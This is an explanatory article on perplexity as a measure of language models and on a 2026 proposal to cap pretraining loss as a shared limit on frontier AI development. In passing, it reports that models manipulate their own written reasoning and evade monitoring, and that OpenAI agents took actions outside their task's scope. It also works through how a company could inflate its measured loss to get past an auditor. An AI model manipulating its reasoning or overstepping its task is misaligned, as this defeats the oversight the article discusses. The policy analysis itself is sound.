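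Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models "emergent". In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps come from scores that give no credit for partial success. The calculation above shows that this can happen, but scoring does not explain every case. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit for inexact answers, and the jumps remained.

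Du and colleagues tested the argument on four-option multiple-choice exams, where long answers cannot be the cause. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability still stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2.

They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It did improve before the threshold, but the models were learning to spread probability evenly across the options rather than to answer the questions. The score only fell towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25: $(1-0.25)^2+3\times0.25^2=0.75$.

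Average loss can fall smoothly even if one ability appears late, because that ability affects only a small share of the tokens. Du and colleagues suggest that a model may have already learned some patterns, such as addition, while it is still improving at predicting the rest of the text. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another proposed cause, competition between circuits that memorize examples and circuits that learn general rules.

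### The effect of wrong options

Multiple-choice accuracy is also hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of wrong options. These are invented probabilities for one question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Most likely wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal of the correct option in nats | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Model's choice | Correct | Wrong |

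The larger model predicts the correct option better than the smaller model does, but still chooses the wrong option. Xia and colleagues saw something similar in the OPT models. As the models improved, perplexity fell on both right and wrong options, and accuracy rose only when the two perplexities began to diverge.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they divided that answer's probability by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of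 questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

The Brier score did not restore the link, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Giving partial credit can therefore remove a jump in scores without making the scores predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also modelling how the probabilities of wrong options change as models grow.

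### Loss on correct answers

Researchers who train base models now often avoid these problems by giving the model a test question and measuring its loss on the correct answer, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. They usually express this loss in bits per byte. If the probability of an 8-byte answer rises from 1/256 to 1/16, the loss falls from 8 bits to 4, or from 1 to 0.5 bits per byte. Accuracy may still be zero if the model assigns another answer a higher probability.

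*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* used this score for trivia, word problems and programming, on which its small models answered almost nothing correctly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a Mamba model's loss on ARC Challenge fell along a regular curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

Loss on answers also varies less than accuracy from one test to the next. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared batch sizes, the number of text samples a model processes before each update. Loss on the answers, measured in bits per byte, generally changed more smoothly with batch size than accuracy did. Where the loss curve had a clear minimum, the best batch size was near 64, as it was for loss on general text.

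To forecast accuracy, researchers can use the loss on answers as an intermediate step. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) did so in two stages:

1. Train a series of small models and fit a formula that predicts the loss on correct answers from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. A common form is $L(N,D)=E+A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}$, in which loss approaches a floor $E$ as both increase.
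2. Fit a second curve that converts this loss into accuracy.

The method predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.8 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for a 13-billion-parameter model. Predicting accuracy directly from $N$ and $D$ gave average errors of more than 30 points. The loss on general web text also worked well as the intermediate step for several tasks, so the specialized loss is not always necessary.

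Loss on correct answers doesn't account for the probabilities of the wrong options, so the second stage can fail if those probabilities change unexpectedly. It is also hard to interpret when an answer has several correct wordings or a model writes out its reasoning first. Developers therefore use it mainly to compare base models and plan training, and they test finished models on the tasks themselves.

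### Human reading times

Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long people take to read each word, since people tend to read surprising words more slowly. Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that larger models, despite their lower perplexity, predicted English reading times less well than smaller ones did. The larger models had learned to predict rare words, such as names, much better than human readers can, so they underestimated how long people would spend reading those words.

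## Perplexity as a basis for limits on frontier AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that the companies developing the most capable AI models agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A perplexity limit would restrict the strength of base models, but developers could still make models more capable through post-training, and they could make a model's perplexity look worse than it is. The limit would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. To work well, it would need outside auditors and limits on other kinds of training.

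### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models and argued that developers should use this measure to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, after which the next limit would apply. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of examining the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

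Two months earlier, Pachocki (2026) had explained in *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI can rely less and less on this kind of monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better base training makes them more capable even when they write out no reasoning. This last point connects perplexity directly to monitoring, since a model that can solve a problem without writing down the steps leaves less for a monitor to read.

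The argument for using perplexity starts from how developers build models. Pachocki describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large amount of text. Benchmarks for particular tasks soon become too easy, whereas OpenAI has followed perplexity for years. Cornelißen lists the values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

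| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful written reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

These are losses, not perplexities. If they are in nats per token, the usual unit, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the newest model. These perplexities are low because the test text is code, which is much easier to predict than the Reddit stories on which Llama-3.3-70B had a perplexity of 13.

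Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027 and doubts that work on monitoring could keep up. He expects more major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones or whether anyone is testing for them.

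### The acceleration in OpenAI's figures

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

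The philosopher Toby Ord has raised two doubts about this curve. One is that its shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI describes the amount of test data as small. A small test set matters less for comparing models than for measuring one of them, because every model was tested on the same code and an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all.

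Ord's other doubt is about the use of code. Recent models have trained with more emphasis on programming, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the losses of publicly available models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses correlated strongly across models, which suggests that the choice of code matters little, but these were not OpenAI's models. OpenAI could answer the question by also publishing its models' losses on ordinary prose.

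A change of tokenizer may have affected the earlier, flatter part of the curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token. The published figures would then understate both GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 and the pace of progress before 2026. But this would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

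These doubts affect how urgent a limit on loss is and where developers should set it. A limit could still be useful, because it would apply to future models whatever caused the bend in OpenAI's curve.

### Choosing a limit

Pachocki named four weaknesses in his proposal: companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity does not correspond to particular abilities, it does not reflect improvements made after base training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

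The first weakness, a mainly practical one, is that each company scores itself on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out. A limit of 0.76 on OpenAI's code would mean something different on Anthropic's, even if the two companies used the same tokenizer. Each company could instead set a limit relative to its own earlier models, but that would hold the leading company and those behind it to different standards. A third party could solve this by testing every model on the same unpublished text and reporting bits per byte. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover, forecasters at the research group AI Futures Project, consider this fairly easy.

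A given loss is harder to interpret. Pachocki's table links values to abilities only in hindsight, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Developers can only set a limit by deciding how far beyond familiar models they are willing to go, because they can't work out the loss at which a model becomes dangerous.

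Even that distance is hard to judge because the minimum loss is unknown. Suppose a developer lowers its loss from 0.76 to 0.73. If the entropy of the test code is 0.70, this halves the divergence between the model and the source, from 0.06 to 0.03, but if the entropy is 0.30, it removes only about 7% of the divergence. As Cornelißen explains, small improvements close to the minimum could correspond to large jumps in ability, so equally spaced limits might not be equally cautious.

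Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about either problem, because both concern when to slow down and they believe developers should already be doing so. They consider alignment, security and society's preparations inadequate. On that view, the current loss is a reasonable place for a first limit. Someone who does not think developers should slow down yet would need better evidence about what happens at lower losses.

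### Different abilities at the same loss

Post-training is a more serious gap. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after base training, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies can manipulate it, and a limit on it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

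To show the first drawback, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models do not all have to take the same tests. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organization that created the index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

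oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures from Kaplan's comparison:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and the resulting gains in score hardly appear in the loss. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have permitted o3 and prohibited GPT-4.5, although o3 scored higher.

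The table also allows a rough estimate of how much base training would have had to improve to match that gain. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At the same rate, a gain of 22 points would require a loss about 0.06 lower than GPT-4o's. This estimate rests on one pair of models, whose post-training may also have differed, so it indicates only the approximate size of the effect.

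Anthropic's models follow a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The wider trend supports Kaplan's point. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and so did not reflect how much faster models began improving during that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

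Kaplan's comparison is still consistent with a link between loss and ability among similar models. Studies that found a close link mostly compared base models, before post-training could make their abilities diverge. A low loss on a fair test indicates a strong base model, and post-training can add to its abilities. But a high loss doesn't limit what a model can do after post-training, and a cap is supposed to set that limit.

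### How much progress a cap would leave

To estimate how fast models could continue to improve under a cap, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public parameters and ECI scores. Developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted it for differences in tokenization. He then fitted an equation of the form

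$$\text{ECI}\approx a+bL+ct$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the release date of the post-trained model, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant $c$ gives the yearly gain for models with the same base loss, which was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

For comparison, the best score among models with public parameters rose by 13.3 points a year once reasoning models were available. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same pattern held under a cap, the best models would gain about 14 points in two years instead of 27. Ivanov therefore concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He does not consider this a decisive objection, since halving the speed may be better than doing nothing and could even be the right amount of slowing.

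All 19 models were reasoning models, so the gain of 6.9 points a year excludes the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. It includes everything that raised scores over time without lowering base loss, such as better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when answering and possibly more training aimed at the benchmarks.

Several assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low:

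- **Separate effects:** The equation assumes that post-training adds the same number of points each year to weak and strong base models. If further gains from post-training require better base models, a cap would slow progress by more than half.
- **Unchanged priorities:** During the period studied, developers could improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would probably move researchers and computing power to post-training, so progress at a fixed loss could become faster.
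- **Similar developers:** Ivanov says it is "far from given" that the result applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not release their models' parameters.

The result was similar whether Ivanov used web text, code or other data. Larger changes to the method, such as including only one company's models, had more effect, but 52% always remained within the range of uncertainty. Even so, 19 models give little information about how companies would behave under a rule that did not exist when the companies trained those models.

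The estimate also describes progress at the frontier. A cap set at the leading company's current loss would not restrict a company with weaker base models until it caught up. The leader might be less willing to accept the cap because its lead could shrink.

Half-speed progress would not help much if it still led quickly to AI that could do AI research better than people. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into such a system, which could then probably design smarter successors despite a cap on perplexity. If they are right, a cap that covers only base models could fail at its main purpose. The proposal's reference to "other measurements" leaves room for a limit on finished models, but the proposal does not specify one.

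### How a company could raise its score

Companies usually want their models' perplexity to look low, but a company under a cap would want it to look high. It would gain nothing from test text leaking into its training data, since that would bring the model closer to the limit. The risk is that the company could make the score worse without making the model less useful.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable, because people can express almost anything without that letter. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but a company might use a subtler version.

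Suppose the limit requires a loss of at least 0.76 nats, and a company's model would score 0.75 without manipulation. The company picks a group of unimportant tokens that make up 0.2% of the test text and trains the model to give each of them about 1/22,000 of its previous probability. Each token's surprisal rises by 10 nats, so the average loss rises by $0.002\times10=0.02$ nats. The model now scores 0.77 and passes, although almost all of its predictions are unchanged.

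A company could also raise the loss by making the model overconfident, although an auditor could correct this by rescaling the model's probabilities. According to oaoage, Kaplan's concerns include the way a company organizes training and the format of the test. For example, a company might move useful text from base training to a later stage and measure the loss before the model has learned from that text.

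Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and check the data for signs of manipulation. Auditors could also briefly train the model further to see whether hidden abilities return. In the example above, a little training on ordinary text might quickly restore the missing probability and bring the loss below the limit. However, some training data might worsen perplexity in a way that is hard to reverse.

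Auditors would also have to judge changes made for legitimate reasons. A company might start training models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in masked words, and ordinary perplexity might then be a weaker measure of their abilities. A new tokenizer could have a similar effect. The rule would need to define the test and when in training it applies, and the definition would have to change as methods changed.

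These problems rule out a cap that relies on each company's own unverified score, but they are less damaging to a cap with independent auditors. Larsen and colleagues regard a numerical limit as less open to manipulation than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, and they expect auditors to catch the most blatant tricks. Kaplan thinks companies could also manipulate benchmark scores such as the ECI, but at greater cost. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* that much depends on whether companies follow the spirit of the rules.

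### The risk of more reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third drawback is that a cap could make matters worse. If companies are not allowed to improve their base models, they will try to get more from reinforcement learning, which he considers possibly more dangerous.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes some of the reasons in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that reinforcement learning can teach good behaviour in the average case, but that the result depends on how well training covers the situations a model will meet. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside the scope of their task. Pachocki also warns that a model with apparently good values can learn to bend its reasoning when training pushes it hard towards difficult goals.

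The same essay also contains an opposing argument. Much of what reasoning models gain from reinforcement learning depends on written reasoning, which developers can examine through chain-of-thought monitoring. Better base training makes models more capable even without written reasoning. Limiting base training could therefore hold back the abilities that are hardest to monitor while leaving more of those that developers can observe. This advantage would shrink if more reinforcement learning also made written reasoning less trustworthy, as Pachocki's account of models manipulating their own reasoning suggests it might.

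There is little direct evidence about which effect would be larger. Kaplan presents measurements in which alignment gets worse with more reinforcement learning, but calls them only suggestive. Mowshowitz shares his concern about reinforcement learning but thinks Kaplan takes the measurements too literally.

This is the strongest objection to adopting a perplexity cap by itself. A measure that covers half of progress can still be useful, but not if capping it pushes the other half in a more dangerous direction. The objection is much weaker if companies also limit the abilities of finished models, because extra reinforcement learning would then bring them closer to the second limit. That limit would have to count reasoning and tool use, which base loss misses.

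### Unused improvements in training methods

A cap on the models that companies train would not stop them from looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. If the companies lifted the cap, or one of them broke it, a developer could apply all the methods at once and return close to the path it would have followed without the cap. Someone could also leak or steal the methods and use them elsewhere.

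If a cap lasted for a year and research continued to find improvements as fast as OpenAI's models improved after February 2026, the first model after the cap could have a loss about 0.16 lower than the last one before it. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. The jump might be smaller, because researchers learn partly from training large models, which the cap would prevent.

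Other ways of slowing AI development have the same problem. Companies that moved computers from AI development to other work could later move them back, and companies that delayed releases would build up unreleased models. Pachocki's proposal would create somewhat less of an overhang than a cap on all abilities, because post-training could continue to improve, but this also makes the cap incomplete.

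An overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. The companies might use that time to improve monitoring, and they could reduce the jump by raising the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict progress in training methods as well. This would be harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, since a new method may begin as an idea or a small experiment. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also mentions the incentive to look for better methods during a cap, and would give at least as much attention to monitoring and to how much AI contributes to developing new models as to the cap itself.

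### Outside checks and additional measures

Developers can measure loss before post-training begins, which is an advantage over tests of finished models. A company that found its base model was beyond the limit could stop before reinforcement learning made it more capable. Mowshowitz quotes Kaplan's judgement that loss is a far better measure of a model's capabilities than the total computation used in training. Under a limit on computation, a company could still build a much stronger model with the same resources by finding more efficient methods. The stronger base model would usually have a lower loss, so a limit on loss could still apply to it.

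Kaplan would combine loss with measures more clearly tied to the risks. oaoage reports that he wants to track models' overall abilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two could reveal a danger even if loss and general capability scores hadn't changed much. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

None of these measures would be reliable if companies only reported their own results. Kaplan's article raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's November essay nor a later one by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside checks. The later essay describes OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its top models. The pause shows that a company can stop voluntarily, but not how others could verify a shared limit.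 In his September essay, Pachocki did favour widely required safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They think some alternatives are better, and acknowledge that adopting the limit might distract from stronger rules. But they expect the benefit of a real shared standard to outweigh that risk, because companies could later add limits on post-training and training methods.
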